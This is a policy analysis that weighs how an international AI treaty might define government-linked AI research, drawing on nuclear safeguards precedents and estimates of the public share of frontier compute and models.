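Under European subsidy law, a government investment made on the same terms as private investors' is normally not state aid. An AI treaty could likewise ignore minority stakes bought on ordinary terms, and count a purchase as funding if it comes with conditions about research, such as training a national model or building a local laboratory. City funds in China often set such conditions, so Zhipu might or might not count as government-funded, depending on its contracts. Those contracts are mostly confidential, so this rule would be harder to check than one based on share ownership.

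### Restructured ownership and front companies

Any fixed ownership threshold gives governments a reason to stay just below it. A state could sell shares until it holds 49%, or move an AI team into a new company partly owned by a friendly private fund. It could also divide a stake among several cities so that none has a majority.

A state can also control a developer less visibly, through a chain of companies. Suppose a ministry owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of an AI developer. Multiplying the shares gives the ministry only 36% of the developer, but it can outvote the other owners at both levels. American sanctions law applies its 50% rule at each step of the chain and adds together the stakes of all sanctioned owners. A treaty could do the same, adding together the holdings of all of a state's ministries, cities and funds.

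Calculating ownership shares does not help if the registered owner is only a front, as at Iran's Kalaye Electric. The International Law Commission allows tribunals to look behind a company that is "a mere device or a vehicle for fraud or evasion", and the protocol's words "on behalf of" have a similar effect, but in both cases someone must first discover that the company is a front.

Defenders of a broad and loosely worded test reply that inspectors can ask for clarification, as the IAEA can under Article 2.c. If the agency finds a question or an inconsistency, Article 4.d gives the state a chance to explain before the agency draws any conclusion. A vague description of the state's link to a project would be an obvious reason to ask.

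This is a reasonable answer for companies the treaty body already knows about. Suppose a government declares a model as private research, but a company register shows that three city funds own 55% of the developer. The treaty body can ask why the model was declared as private, and the government then has to change its entry or commit to an explanation that later evidence may contradict.

The category helps much less with a front company that appears in no declaration. Inspectors would need a lead from another source, such as a large purchase of chips, a scientific paper with an unfamiliar affiliation, or an employee willing to talk. Even then, a government could reply that the company is private and deny knowing anything about its work.

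Under trade law, if a government refuses to hand over documents about a state-owned company, the investigating authority may decide on the facts it has, and it can still find that the company is a public body. An AI treaty could give its own body the same power. For example, if a government did not answer a question about ownership within 60 days, the developer's research would count as state-linked. Governments would resist this, and a treaty body could misuse it. But without something like it, a government would face few consequences for refusing to answer.

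### When is research "specifically authorized"?

Giving permission can also link a government to research that it neither owns nor funds. The IAEA's guidelines use the broader word "licensing". They are only advice, but nearly all the states that submitted declarations before 2004 followed them. That gives the word some weight, although a state can follow a reporting format without agreeing with every interpretation in it.

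The treaty's wording suggests three conditions for a specific authorization. It should name a project, not just a company or type of product. It should come before the work, since nobody can authorize research that is already finished. Officials must also be able to refuse, because otherwise the researcher is only notifying them.

#### China's registration of AI services

Since August 2023, China has required companies to register generative AI services, such as chatbots, that are open to the public and could influence public opinion. Companies submit a safety assessment and details of their algorithm to the internet regulator. A 2024 technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must answer at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 or more acceptably. Officials also run their own tests and can in effect keep a service off the market. By the end of 2024, 302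 services had passed.

Chinese officials can refuse registration, and each registration names a service. But a company normally applies with a finished model, and the rules don't cover research on models that it doesn't offer to the public in China. A laboratory could train ten models and register one, and nobody would have authorized the other nine. Registration therefore doesn't make the research state-linked, although it keeps the Chinese government well informed about the models that reach the public.

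#### Licences to export chips

The United States requires licences for exports of advanced AI chips to many countries. In September 2025, the Commerce Department licensed Microsoft to ship chips equivalent to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s to the United Arab Emirates. Running at 40% of their top speed, the shipped chips could complete the example training run in under seven weeks.

Officials can refuse an export licence before the research begins. The licence specifies a shipment and a buyer. Microsoft planned to use its chips to run models from several developers, and its licence did not depend on any one training run. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions on Weaponizable Advanced Technology* (2026), a bill introduced in April, likewise focuses on recipients, targeting exports to "high-risk actors".

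An equipment licence may be why American officials put General Electric's laser enrichment test in the first tier of the country's nuclear declaration. But that licence would have covered equipment for one experiment at one site, while ten thousand chips can serve thousands of unrelated projects, so the case is a limited guide to chip licences.

A licence's conditions could still make research declarable. If the United States allowed a chip export only on condition that it approved each large training run on those chips, it would be specifically authorizing research in another country. It would then have to declare that research, because the category covers research carried out "anywhere".

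#### The American proposals

Congress has several proposals before it for regulating the most capable models, and they place the government's decision at quite different points.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. These audits would not be a form of authorization, because they examine companies that are already operating.

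The U.S. Senate bill *S. 2938*, introduced by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. It would bar anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without taking part, with a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations. The government would also receive detailed information about a system's training and architecture. It would then know enough to declare the training in detail under a treaty, although it would not have authorized it.

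A third group, led by Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, is negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judges unsafe. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that companies could challenge a decision in federal court and that the negotiators had published no text. The power would apply to specific models, but only after companies had trained them.

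Only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would clearly involve the government before the work begins. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written its rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, also calls for "model review processes" before the pause ends.

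Accounts of what would follow the pause differ. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) says firms would submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) mentions only the approval before deployment. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes permits for laboratories to work on "advanced" AI, with the department setting and adjusting the threshold.

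If officials can reject a development plan, accepting it is a specific authorization. If they can only receive the plan, filing it is a notification. A permit that covers all of a laboratory's advanced work resembles a general business licence and authorizes no particular project.

| Measure | Names a project? | Comes before the work? | Can officials refuse? | Specific authorization? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
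| China's registration | A service | No, before launch | In practice, yes | No |
| Chip export licence | A shipment and a buyer | Yes | Yes | Not without conditions on training |
| Obernolte–Trahan audits | A company | No | No | No |
| Hawley–Blumenthal evaluation | A system | No, before deployment | Only if the developer doesn't take part | No |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | A model | No, before release | Yes | No |
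| Sanders–Casar development plans | Probably | Yes | Unclear | Yes, if officials can reject a plan |

The Sanders–Casar bill could also lead to authorizations in another way. It would ban systems with certain "precursor characteristics", which, according to Roll Call, would include the capacity to deceive humans or to modify the system's own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, argues that AI already in use has these traits. If regulators responded by granting exceptions one system at a time, each exception for further development would also be a specific authorization.

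None of these proposals has become law. Cappelletti thought the Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, but Wilkins reported in November that it was gaining support as Democrats prepared to take control.

### If every large training run needs approval

If a country, or the AI treaty itself, requires approval for each training run above some amount of compute, the approval meets all three conditions because it names a run, comes before it and can be refused. Each approved run then belongs in the first tier, regardless of who owns or funds the developer. Every private developer that trains a large model would have state-linked research, and the second tier would cover none of these runs.

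With a low threshold, this would happen well below the frontier. Scher and colleagues, for instance, would require approval for runs of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP or more, including those by universities and small start-ups. One H100 chip can do that much computation in about 7,000 hours, which would cost roughly $20,000 to rent.

How completely the distinction disappears depends on what officials approve. Take a country with four private developers, each of which plans three large training runs and 100 smaller projects a year, none with any other link to the state:

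| What the state approves | Projects in the first tier |
|---|---|
| Each large training run | 12 |
| Each developer's research programme for the year, project by project | 412 |
| Each developer, through a general licence | None on a narrow reading of "specifically", 412 if any licence counts |

In the first row, the 400 smaller projects stay private. They could include the search for better training methods, which is the closest AI equivalent of centrifuge research done without uranium. A category based on approval of training runs would therefore cover much of what a treaty body could already learn by monitoring chips, and omit much of the research that declarations are meant to cover.

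There is a good case for accepting the result anyway. A government that approves a training run has read the plan and can refuse permission if the company leaves something out, so the objection Germany and Japan raised in the 1990s, that governments could not reliably get such information from companies, has less force here. Relying on approval also avoids many arguments about ownership. China would not have to explain its relationship with Zhipu, and the United States could not keep a large run out of the first tier on the grounds that its developer is private. Because the two countries organise their industries so differently, a treaty that covered only state-owned developers would look one-sided to China.

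One objection to basing the duty to declare on approval under national law is that a country with strict rules would have to declare a great deal, while a country with none might declare almost nothing. A government could avoid the duty by repealing its safety law or not passing one. Some officials would also worry that if they declared a company's training run as state-linked, the declaration could be used against the state after an accident, since the International Law Commission regards it as widely accepted that a state answers for private conduct it has in fact authorized. That worry seems manageable, because a regulator's permission is different from an instruction to act, and a treaty could provide that a declaration has no bearing on responsibility.

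Opponents can also point to the wording. "Funded", "controlled" and "on behalf of" all describe research in which the state has some stake, so "specifically authorized" could mean research that the state has decided should happen, rather than research it merely permits. Similarly, a building permit doesn't turn a private house into a public project. The negotiators' earlier draft had only "authorized", so "specifically" must have been added to exclude something.

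This argument works well for registrations, export licences and permits for whole companies, but badly for the approval of one named training run. Such an approval is hard to describe as anything but a specific authorization, and the IAEA's reference to licensing makes it harder still. Drafters who want to keep approved private runs out of the first tier would therefore have to write an exception rather than rely on the word "specifically".

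They would probably do better to accept the result and remove its worst incentive. If the treaty itself set the threshold and required every party to approve runs above it, no government could shorten its declaration by regulating less. Approvals under national law alone could then stay outside the test, so a country would not take on new treaty duties by passing a stricter safety law than its neighbours.

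## How much frontier AI research the duty would reach

Nobody directly measures how much frontier AI research has a link to a state, but four kinds of evidence allow a rough estimate: who owns the computers, who pays for the research, who releases the leading models and who invented the methods behind them. Each has serious gaps, but they all suggest the state's share is small. Worldwide, state bodies and grant holders seem to do between 1% and 20% of the work, depending on the measure. Counting contractors or licensed companies as well could raise that share greatly, by amounts that vary between countries.

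### Who owns the computers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists about 500 AI supercomputers, found through company announcements, a public ranking of fast computers and web searches. In March 2025, companies owned about 80% of their total performance and public bodies (governments and universities) about 15%. The rest came from machines with both kinds of owner, or from private projects that got more than a quarter of their money from a government. In 2019, public bodies owned about 60%.

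The 15% estimate of the public share is probably too high. The list covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, and governments tend to announce their machines while many companies do not. If the list includes every public machine but only 15% of all capacity, public bodies own 15% of that 15%, or about 2% of the world's capacity. If it misses public and private machines at the same rate, their share stays at 15%.

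The public share of total performance on Epoch AI's list of machines was 15% in March 2025 and has probably fallen since. The research group found that the total performance of public machines grew 1.8-fold a year and that of private ones 2.7-fold. At those rates, the public share would have fallen to about 12% by the end of 2025 and would be about 8% by the end of 2026.

Chip sales offer a check on these figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) uses company accounts, analysts' reports and research on large data centres to estimate who bought the leading AI chips sold in recent years. It estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the total computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%.

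That leaves about 24% for everyone else. Even if governments owned all of that and all the Chinese chips, they would have only 29%. The real figure must be far lower, because the 24% includes xAI, dozens of smaller cloud companies and businesses that run their own chips.

The ownership figures for China matter a great deal for a treaty, but they are weak. "China" in this dataset means companies based there, whether or not the state owns them, and the 5% leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. The dataset also defines ownership loosely, since outside investors own part of some data centres.

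Government-backed projects are harder to classify, because companies appear to own most of them. Whether they count as state-linked depends on the terms of the support. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for investments that governments outside the United States support, and these made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's chips provide about two-thirds of the world's AI compute, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. Multiplying the two shares suggests that roughly 10% of new compute goes to such projects.

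*The Rise of Sovereign AI*, by the Washington think tank CNAS, found that governments and their partners announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. Only 32% of the projects it tracks aim to develop or adapt models.

#### From owners to users

The state-link test concerns research, so it matters more who uses a computer than who owns it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers had at the end of 2025, measured as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same top speed:

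| Developer | Estimated H100 equivalents, December 2025 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These estimates total about 6.1 million, or 38% of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI thinks were operating worldwide. No state owns any of the five companies.

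In 2025, about half of OpenAI's compute went to research and training, and the rest to running its products. If the same was true of the other four companies, the five together used about 3 million H100 equivalents for research. Public machines had between 2% and 12% of the world total, or 320,000 to 1.9 million H100 equivalents, but they are also used for other work, such as simulating galaxies and nuclear reactors. If a tenth of their time went to frontier AI research, which is only a guess, that would be 32,000 to 190,000 H100 equivalents. On these figures, the public share of frontier research compute was between 1% and 6%.

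This leaves out public researchers who rent commercial machines, which would raise the share, and Chinese companies, which would lower it.

### Who pays for the research

The US government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Private investment in American AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, about 14 times that total.

The comparison exaggerates the gap between private and public research spending, because much of the private money goes to building data centres and selling products. The public total may also include spending on things other than research, since a contract can pay for finished software.

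American civilian agencies spend about $3 billion a year on AI research. Among AI companies' costs, compute has the best public estimates. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026. At that rate, it spends as much as the civilian agencies' yearly AI research budget about every four weeks.

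Some of that money pays for answering customers' questions. A rough estimate for 2026 can allow for this:

- OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.
- Anthropic would spend about $40 billion in a year at its third-quarter rate.
- If half of each goes to research, as at OpenAI in 2025, the two companies spend about $45 billion on research compute (an estimate).
- The public share is then 3 ÷ (3 + 45), or about 6% (an estimate).

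The estimate leaves out all the other companies and every researcher's salary, and including them would lower the public share. It also leaves out defence research, some of it secret, which would raise the share by an unknown amount.

European governments spent about $3.7 billion on AI contracts over the same twelve years, including $1.6 billion from Britain. Spending is rising, and Britain spent $454 million in 2024 alone. Still, Anthropic now spends the European total in about five weeks. The European figure probably understates public support, because free time on public supercomputers isn't recorded as a contract.

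There seems to be no comparable figure for China. Government money there reaches developers through ministries, city vouchers and investment funds, and some of it buys shares. Spending figures are therefore least informative for China, whose state-linked research other governments would probably most want to know about.

### Who releases the leading models

The AI Index also counts "notable" models, using a list that Epoch AI compiles by hand. A model can qualify by advancing the state of the art, by its historical importance or by being highly cited. In 2025 the list gained 95 models:

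| Developer | Notable models, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 87 | 92% |
| Universities and companies together | 5 | 5% |
| Universities alone | 1 | 1% |
| Others | 2 | 2% |

Even if all eight models from outside the company group were state-linked, they would make up only 8% of the total. American organisations contributed to 50 of the models and Chinese ones to 30. South Korea came third with five.

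The count dates from 12 February 2026, and its compilers warn that it isn't a census. It counts a small specialised model and a giant general-purpose one equally. It also classifies models by who developed them, although the state-link test depends partly on who paid. South Korea's LG AI Research, for example, is classified as a company and released four of the 95 models. But the government pays for the chips used in its entry in the national AI contest, so that work would be state-linked.

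### Where the methods came from

Universities do better at inventing training methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 methods used to train Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Barnett chose them because they were among the best open models of their day and their developers had described the training in detail. He traced each method to the paper that introduced it and estimated the compute used in that paper's experiments.

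By his classification, 29 of the methods came from companies and seven, or 19%, from universities. The university methods include AdamW, a widely used procedure for adjusting a model's parameters during training, and FlashAttention, which produces the same result as the standard attention calculation but moves less data in and out of memory.

Inventing a method costs less than training a model, which probably explains most of the difference. Six of the seven university methods needed less than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, about what one H100 chip does in a month at 40% of its top speed. A university can afford that but not a frontier training run.

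By Barnett's figures, a compute floor of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for declarations, the level considered earlier for public computing awards, would have missed 29 of the 36 methods. Nine of those used almost no compute, because they only rearranged calculations whose result was already known. The share of methods missed may shrink with time. Five of the eight methods from 2024 were above the floor. The compute behind new methods has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett projects that the typical one will need around 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by 2028.

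A simple count gives every method equal weight, though some matter more than others. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents partly extrapolated evidence that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The other was Chinchilla scaling, a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it is trained on. Google researchers introduced the Transformer, and Google-owned DeepMind worked out Chinchilla scaling. If methods are weighted by their effect, the universities' share is probably well below 19%.

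The 19% figure has other weaknesses. Barnett gives each paper a single label, although some were joint work. For example, he counts LLM.int8(), a way of running models with less memory, as a company method, but its first author was a doctoral student at the University of Washington. The catalogue also omits methods that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have kept secret, and it covers only pretraining, the first stage of training. Company researchers do much of the later work, such as teaching models to reason, so universities' share would probably be lower in a fuller list.

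Nor is a university method always state-linked. A company may have paid for it, and the basic-research exclusion would exempt some of the rest.

### Three readings in four places

Drafters could write the state-link test in a narrow, middle or broad form. The narrow form covers state bodies, universities and anyone with a grant. The middle form adds state-owned companies and contractors, and the broad form also adds companies that work under a licence.

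No single measure works for every region. For the United States and China, the table uses the notable models of 2025, which the AI Index credits to named organisations. Europe had only two notable models that year, so the table uses public bodies' share of AI compute in the European Union. For the Gulf, it uses the four best-known families of home-grown language models. The totals of 50 and 30 come from the Index, and every other number is an estimate.

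| Reading | United States (50 models) | China (30 models) | European Union (compute) | Gulf (4 model families) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: state bodies and grants | About 4 (8%) | About 5 (17%) | 5–33% | All 4 |
| Middle: adds state-owned companies and contractors | About 4 if only the contracted work counts; about 47 (94%) if the whole company does | About 8 (27%); more if contractors' other work counts | Slightly more | All 4 |
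| Broad: adds licensed companies | No change under present law | All 30, if registration counts as a licence | No change under present law | All 4 |

#### The American figures

The Index credits three models to the University of Illinois and one to the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that won a federal grant in 2025 to build open models. If public money supported each one, that makes four publicly funded models. The tally lists 20 organisations, so it could omit a university with a single model. It also credits a joint model to every organisation involved.

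The government owns no major AI developer, so the total under the middle reading depends mainly on how much contractor research it includes. OpenAI had 19 notable models, Google 12, Anthropic seven and xAI five, a total of 43. Each company received a Pentagon award worth up to $200 million in mid-2025. If such an award made a company's whole research programme state-linked, the total would rise from about four to 47. If it covered only the work under the contract, the total would stay at about four, since military versions of commercial models don't appear on the list.

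The 94% figure therefore results from one drafting choice, and it is unstable. The Pentagon has since broken with Anthropic, and without Anthropic's seven models the total would drop to 40, even though the research itself had not changed.

#### The Chinese figures

Tsinghua University took part in four notable models and the Shenzhen institute of the Chinese University of Hong Kong in one, for a total of five. Zhipu AI had three more, which count only if the city funds that bought its shares attached conditions about research. The tally includes no majority state-owned companies, although China Telecom has trained a very large model.

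The middle figure could be much too low. China's ministries and armed forces presumably have contracts with large technology companies, but outsiders can't list them as they can the Pentagon's.

Under the broad reading, the duty's reach depends on whether China's registration of public AI services counts. Registration isn't a specific authorization, but a treaty that used the looser word "licensing" could well include it, and would then cover nearly every Chinese developer.

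#### Europe and the Gulf

JUPITER, a public supercomputer that opened in Germany in 2025, probably provides between 5% and 9% of the European Union's AI supercomputing capacity. It has about 24,000 chips similar in speed to the H100. Before it opened, Pilz and colleagues found AI supercomputers in the EU equal to about 50,000 H100s. Their list covers only 10–20% of capacity, so the true total before JUPITER was probably between 250,000 and 500,000. JUPITER would make up about a third of the listed capacity if it were added. Including older public machines would raise the public share a little.

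The middle reading would cover, for example, any model that the French company Mistral trained for the defence ministry. Europe has no licensing system for training, though the AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission about models that took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train.

All four Gulf model families involve a state body. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi makes Falcon, and the Saudi data authority started ALLaM. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which Abu Dhabi's government founded, worked with the company G42 on K2 Think and Jais. So almost all of the Gulf's own AI research would be declarable, however the category is read.

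Foreign research in the Gulf may soon be much larger. In Epoch AI's list, the three largest planned sites there would draw 7 gigawatts: 5 at a campus in Abu Dhabi, 1.5 at a private site in Saudi Arabia and 0.5 for the Saudi company Humain. The list classifies the Abu Dhabi and Humain sites, which make up 5.5 of the 7 gigawatts (79%), as mixed public and private. OpenAI is due to use part of the Abu Dhabi campus. If the state's share in the buildings were enough to trigger the duty, the United Arab Emirates would have to declare an American company's research that the United States would not have to declare. An exemption for ordinary paid rental would avoid this.

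### How the wording would affect negotiations

Going by the table, a contractor clause that counted everything a contractor does would bring in about 94% of the notable American models and, on public evidence, perhaps 27% of the Chinese ones. A licence clause that counted anyone with a licence would bring in nearly all the Chinese models but, under present law, no additional American ones.

Each government would therefore have a reason to propose wording that binds the other. American negotiators could sincerely argue that Chinese companies answer to the state through state shareholdings, party influence and registration. Chinese negotiators could reply that the biggest American developers have contracts with the Pentagon. A definition based on either argument might look neutral to someone who hadn't counted the companies it covers.

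China would be right to object to the narrow reading, even though it looks more balanced because it covers about four models on one side and five on the other. It would leave about 46 American models and 25 Chinese ones undeclared, and the American companies have far more compute. China has only three of the world's 60 largest AI data centres, including those under construction, according to Epoch AI figures reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). A treaty limited to state-linked research would therefore leave out most of the work of the United States, which is in the lead.

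The United States would worry about wording that required its companies to declare their research, because its rivals would learn something about what those companies were working on. A one-paragraph description of a new training method could be more useful to a competitor than a similar entry about reactor fuel. The American lead lies in company research that would otherwise go undeclared, so American officials would have little reason to disclose it unless they got something comparable in return.

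The nuclear system also has a large imbalance, since the five recognised nuclear-weapon states agreed to weaker duties than other countries. That worked because a separate treaty had already divided countries into two groups. No such division exists for AI, and middle powers would probably resist one.

Countries that are behind in AI often depend more on public money and state institutions, so they would declare a larger share of their work than the leaders. The Gulf states would declare almost everything. Europe's largest open-model project, the EUROPA consortium, won its computing time in a public contest and would have to be declared, while a much larger American training run might not. A government could reasonably ask why it must declare its small national model when OpenAI's next model is exempt.

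A single approval threshold set in the treaty would reduce these arguments, because a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is the same size whether it takes place in Beijing or California. The threshold would still miss the smaller runs that make up most research.

Even basic statistics could be disputed. Pilz and colleagues put China's share of AI computing at about 15% in March 2025, while Epoch AI's ownership data put it at just over 5% at the end of the year. The first figure is based on where supercomputers are located, in a sample with patchy Chinese coverage, and the second on who bought chips through official channels. A negotiator could cite the higher figure to argue that China is a close rival, or the lower one to argue that it is a distant one.

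### What stays inside the companies

If the duty applied only to state-linked research, it would miss the largest body of frontier work, and the most secret.

Half of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100 equivalents is about 870,000. Running at 40% of their top speed, these would perform about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP a day, so at the end of 2025 OpenAI's research side could have completed the example training run every day. Across Epoch AI's range for the company's compute, the figure is between 0.7 and 1.2 runs a day.

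Few of those operations go into a model that anyone outside will use. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, and it reports a similar pattern at other developers. A rough calculation for 2025 gives a similar result. OpenAI's total compute grew from about 386,000 H100 equivalents to 1.74 million over the year, averaging around 900,000. If half of that went to research, it would have been enough for about 190 example runs. If each of OpenAI's 19 notable models had needed a separate run of that size, those runs would have used only a tenth of the research compute. A few of the models may have needed much more, but many probably needed far less.

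#### Experiments and unreleased models

Nearly all the experiments stay private. The published experiments behind Barnett's 36 methods used about 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in total. At the end of 2025, OpenAI could have repeated all of them in about 70 minutes with its research compute. Barnett's figures understate the compute the methods took, since papers seldom report failed attempts. But even if the true total were 100 times higher, OpenAI could have done it all in five days.

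Companies also train models that they never release, some to test an idea before spending more on it and others to produce training data for smaller models. A list of notable models can include an unreleased one only if its developer describes it, so nobody can count the rest.

Even the released models come with less information than they used to. In 2025, developers published no training code for 80 of the 95 notable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training time of several of their largest systems. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that companies may also keep their best methods from spreading by guarding their data or discoveries. Some methods may work only with one company's combination of models and chips.

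The Transformer and Chinchilla scaling became public because Google and DeepMind chose to publish them. A company that made a comparable discovery now would have strong commercial reasons to keep it secret. If the company kept it secret, outsiders might learn of it only through the next model, and the company's government would have no duty to report it under the state-link test.

#### Research by AI agents

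Companies increasingly use AI agents for research. These are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, for instance by writing code, running an experiment and deciding what to try next. By autumn 2026, OpenAI's research side was spending enough on coding agents that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* was tracking the expense.

AI agents remove one of the limits on how much research a company can do. The typical method in Barnett's catalogue, excluding methods that used almost no compute, took about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP of reported experiments. OpenAI therefore had enough research compute to repeat a typical paper's experiments about 11,000 times a day. No human staff could design and interpret that many experiments, but a large number of agents might do much of that work.

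Research by AI agents would be hard to declare even if the duty did extend to companies. The nuclear form is designed for projects with a title, a purpose and an expected end date. An agent might start an experiment, abandon it within hours and start five others based on the result. Reporting each one would be pointless, so the entries would have to describe programmes, stating what the agents are trying to improve, how much compute they may use and which people are responsible for them.

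The state-link test is fairly easy to apply to agents, because an agent is a tool and the link depends on who directs the work. If scientists at Los Alamos use a company's agents to look for a better training method, the laboratory is doing the research and the United States would declare it. The work is private if the company uses the same agents to develop its own next model.

A company might improve its agents after learning from a government laboratory's use of them. The improvement would be private research even though public work had prompted it. The connection would be hard to trace and probably not worth tracing.

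### The objection that the declared work is already public

Under the narrow reading, universities would submit many of the entries, and universities publish their research. Researchers who use the American NAIRR computers have to make their results openly available. All seven university methods in Barnett's catalogue appeared in publicly available papers. Chinese research is also visible, at least among the most-cited papers. The AI Index found that China accounted for 33 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2021 and 41 in 2024. A sceptic could therefore argue that the duty would create a great deal of paperwork to report research that a treaty body could find online.

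Declaring research that will be published anyway would add little information. A declaration might arrive some months before the paper, which matters a little in a fast-moving field, and it would give the project's location and sponsor, which papers sometimes leave vague. These gains alone would persuade few governments to sign a treaty.

The usual reply is that the duty exists for unpublished projects, especially secret state ones. Outsiders could easily miss such a project. The example training run needs 90 days on 10,000 H100s, or 0.05% of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI cites an estimate that more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips reached China in 2024 despite American export controls, enough for ten such runs at once if all were H100s. Ownership statistics can't rule out a hidden programme of this size in any large country.

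A duty to declare would not reveal the programme either, but omitting it would be a breach, as omitting Iran's centrifuge workshop would have been if the rules had applied. Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty restricts some research outright, would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. Both work better with a list of declared laboratories and projects, because an employee can report a specific laboratory that is missing from it, and an inspector can ask a scientist why a project no longer appears on it.

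The routine university entries also help here, because they show what normal activity looks like. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin about it. A treaty body with several years of declarations could similarly notice that a group of well-known researchers had stopped appearing in them.

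The reply is a good reason to include state bodies, and it justifies some tedious paperwork, but it is a much weaker defence of a duty that covers only them. Secret state AI projects may exist, but there is little public evidence of any that rivals the leading companies. The companies' own unpublished research certainly exists and uses millions of chips. A state that wanted to hide an AI programme would also be tempted to put it in a private company, where inspectors would first have to prove its link to the state. If companies had no duty to report their own work, the programme's absence from the declarations would not look suspicious.

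## Extending the duty to private AI research

The second tier of the Additional Protocol covers some private research, but it requires states only to make "every reasonable effort" to report work on enrichment, reprocessing and the processing of certain wastes. Copying that tier into an AI treaty would be the simplest way to fill the gap, though it would add little without changes.

The IAEA says its guidelines use softer wording because a state may be unable to obtain some information. But a government can gain access to more information by passing a law, as the United States did. US records show how a second tier works when companies must report.

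### How the United States made companies report

The United States signed its Additional Protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1998, but Congress did not pass the implementing law until 2006, and the Commerce Department published its regulations on 31 October 2008. Turning the treaty's wording into a duty on companies took ten years. An AI treaty would need to bind companies much sooner.

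The department's Bureau of Industry and Security collects the reports. Under its *Reporting requirements*, a company "must" report private research on the three subjects. The company's duty is thus stricter than the American government's duty to the IAEA, which is only to make an effort. Under the 2006 law, each violation can bring a fine of up to $25,000, and people who wilfully refuse can be imprisoned for up to five years.

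Companies report by 31 January on the previous calendar year, which gives officials three and a half months to check the entries before the IAEA's deadline of 15 May. A company has 30 days to correct an error it discovers and 15 days to answer an IAEA request for clarification. Under its *Compliance review* rule, the bureau also sends occasional requests for information to check compliance, and companies must reply within 30 days.

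#### Two forms for the two tiers

Each company decides which tier its research belongs in. A flow chart in the bureau's *Report Handbook for Locations* assigns projects with government involvement to Form AP-3 and those without it to Form AP-4. On both forms, the company gives much the same details as in the IAEA's sample entries and ticks a box for the project's stage, from theoretical analysis to prototype.

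The forms differ mainly in what the company has to disclose about its backers. On *Form AP-3*, it names the main government agency involved and describes that agency's role. On *Form AP-4*, it lists its other sponsors and collaborators, including foreign governments, and any foreign organisation that owns all or part of the site.

The foreign sponsors matter because the American test concerns links to the American government. If an Abu Dhabi agency paid a California start-up to train a model, the start-up would use the private form, while the United Arab Emirates might have to declare the same project as state-linked research. A treaty body could then compare the two entries.

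The forms also follow the treaty's wording a little loosely. Their headings refer to research that the government has "specifically authorized", but the instructions on both shorten this to "authorized". The shorter wording would change the tier of few nuclear research projects, but an AI company with only a general licence might conclude that it had to report all its research as state-linked.

#### One private form in a year

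For 2022, companies, universities and other bodies sent the Bureau of Industry and Security 42 forms for research with government involvement and one for research without it. These figures come from the bureau's *Supporting Statement 0694-0135*, a 2023 document that justifies the paperwork. They leave out the Energy and Defense Departments' own sites, which the bureau does not regulate.

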